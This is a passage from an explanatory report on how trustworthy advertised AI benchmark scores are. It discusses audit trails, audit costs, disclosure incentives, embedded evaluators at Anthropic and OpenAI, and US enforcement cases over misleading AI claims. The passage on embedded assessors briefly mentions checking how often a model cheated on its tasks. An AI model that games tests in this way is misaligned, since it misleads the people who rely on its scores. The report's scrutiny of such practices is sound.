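- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard when they advertise scores on internal tests.

The second score could change how two models compare. Suppose each passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so they tie at 80% on the leaderboard, and the second score excludes the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed. If model A passed 10 of those 82 tasks and model B passed 40, their scores on the other 418 would be 93% and 86%. OpenAI published its findings about the benchmark but, according to Ganhotra, not its verdict on each task, so outsiders could not calculate the second score.

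Current practice falls far short of the proposal. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described the benchmark, harness, model settings, costs and failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain, but the finding about cost is easy to check.

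Leaks would be the hardest item to report honestly. Ganhotra cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared tasks from two coding benchmarks with models' pretraining data and found that models did far better on the most similar tasks. An audit trail could include that comparison, but only a developer willing to search its own training data could supply it. For closed models, the designer would have to rely on weaker checks or on the developer's word.

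#### Who would pay?

A large AI company can easily afford a careful review that would be expensive for a university. OpenAI had at least six engineers look at each of 138 tasks, for a total of at least 828 reviews. If each review took two hours at $100 an hour (both figures are guesses), the total would be about $166,000, and reviewing all 500 tasks in the same way would cost $600,000. A volunteer team might skip this work because of the cost.

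AI can do some of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that examine individual tasks for problems such as hidden dependencies on the computer's set-up. OpenAI's second coding audit also used agents, but they and the human engineers disagreed about how many tasks were broken. People will probably have to check at least the doubtful cases for some time.

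If developers paid auditors directly, the conflict that affects Arena would recur. A leaderboard's operator could instead charge every entrant the same fee and choose the auditor, so no developer could threaten to take its business elsewhere. Large buyers or governments could also share the cost, since they use the results.

#### Would it survive competition?

A developer that publishes a lower, cleaner score may lose customers to one that advertises only the higher number. But in 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a well-known economic argument for why sellers would disclose their quality anyway. Suppose three developers have clean scores of 80%, 70% and 60%, and buyers assume that any developer that publishes nothing is average. The developer with 80% gains by publishing. Buyers then expect the two silent developers to average 65%, so the one with 70% gains by publishing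 too. Buyers can then infer that the last developer has the lowest score.

The argument depends on buyers noticing that an audit is missing and drawing the right conclusion. Someone who sees one percentage in a sales presentation will do neither. A voluntary audit trail would therefore probably survive only among expert buyers. It would have a much better chance if a major leaderboard refused to list scores without one, although a developer could respond by reporting its best results on internal tests instead.

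### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers gave outsiders much deeper access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed range of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

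These arrangements are mostly about risk. METR did estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving in capability, but mainly because that bears on risk. Neither arrangement appears to include checking the coding and maths scores in launch announcements. Redactions can also matter a great deal, even when assessors are free to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, saying it could help other developers move faster.

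People with this access could check advertised scores if the companies let them. They could find out how many versions a developer tested before choosing one, whether the training data contained test items, and how often the model cheated. An evaluator outside the company can seldom establish any of these. A developer might accept such a check for its most important claims, but it could then no longer choose its best result after seeing them all.

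### Penalties for false claims

US law already forbids misleading claims about products, including AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that mislead investors. Both have brought cases about AI, mostly against small companies.

Several US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases have concerned claims about AI performance. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The company had not tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. The FTC also acted against Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it was 53% accurate on ordinary text. Workado had to stop making claims it could not support, but it paid no fine.

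In the case closest to a leaderboard dispute, the FTC accused IntelliVision in December 2024 of claiming, without adequate evidence, that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market. The FTC cited tests by the US standards agency NIST, in which the software was not among the 100 best. IntelliVision accepted an order against unsupported claims and paid no fine.

The SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI. In April 2025 US authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping company Nate, with fraud, alleging that he had told investors that AI completed most purchases when people were completing them.

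None of these cases concerned a language model's score on a public benchmark, and no company appears to have been penalized in the US over one. Such a case would be hard to win. Benchmark claims are often accurate when read with their conditions, as Chen's statement about "aggressive" settings was, and Meta had described its Arena entry as experimental. Publishing an accurate number can still break the law if it misleads buyers, but the FTC would have to show that the missing information was likely to affect their decisions.

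California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million. The law is therefore more likely to apply to a developer that hides its model's ability to plan a biological attack than to one that exaggerates a coding score.

In an earlier case from the computer industry, buyers sued Intel, alleging that it had manipulated benchmarks to make its Pentium 4 chip look faster than a rival's. Intel denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2014 to a settlement that let people who had bought computers with the chip between November 2000 and June 2002 claim $15 each.
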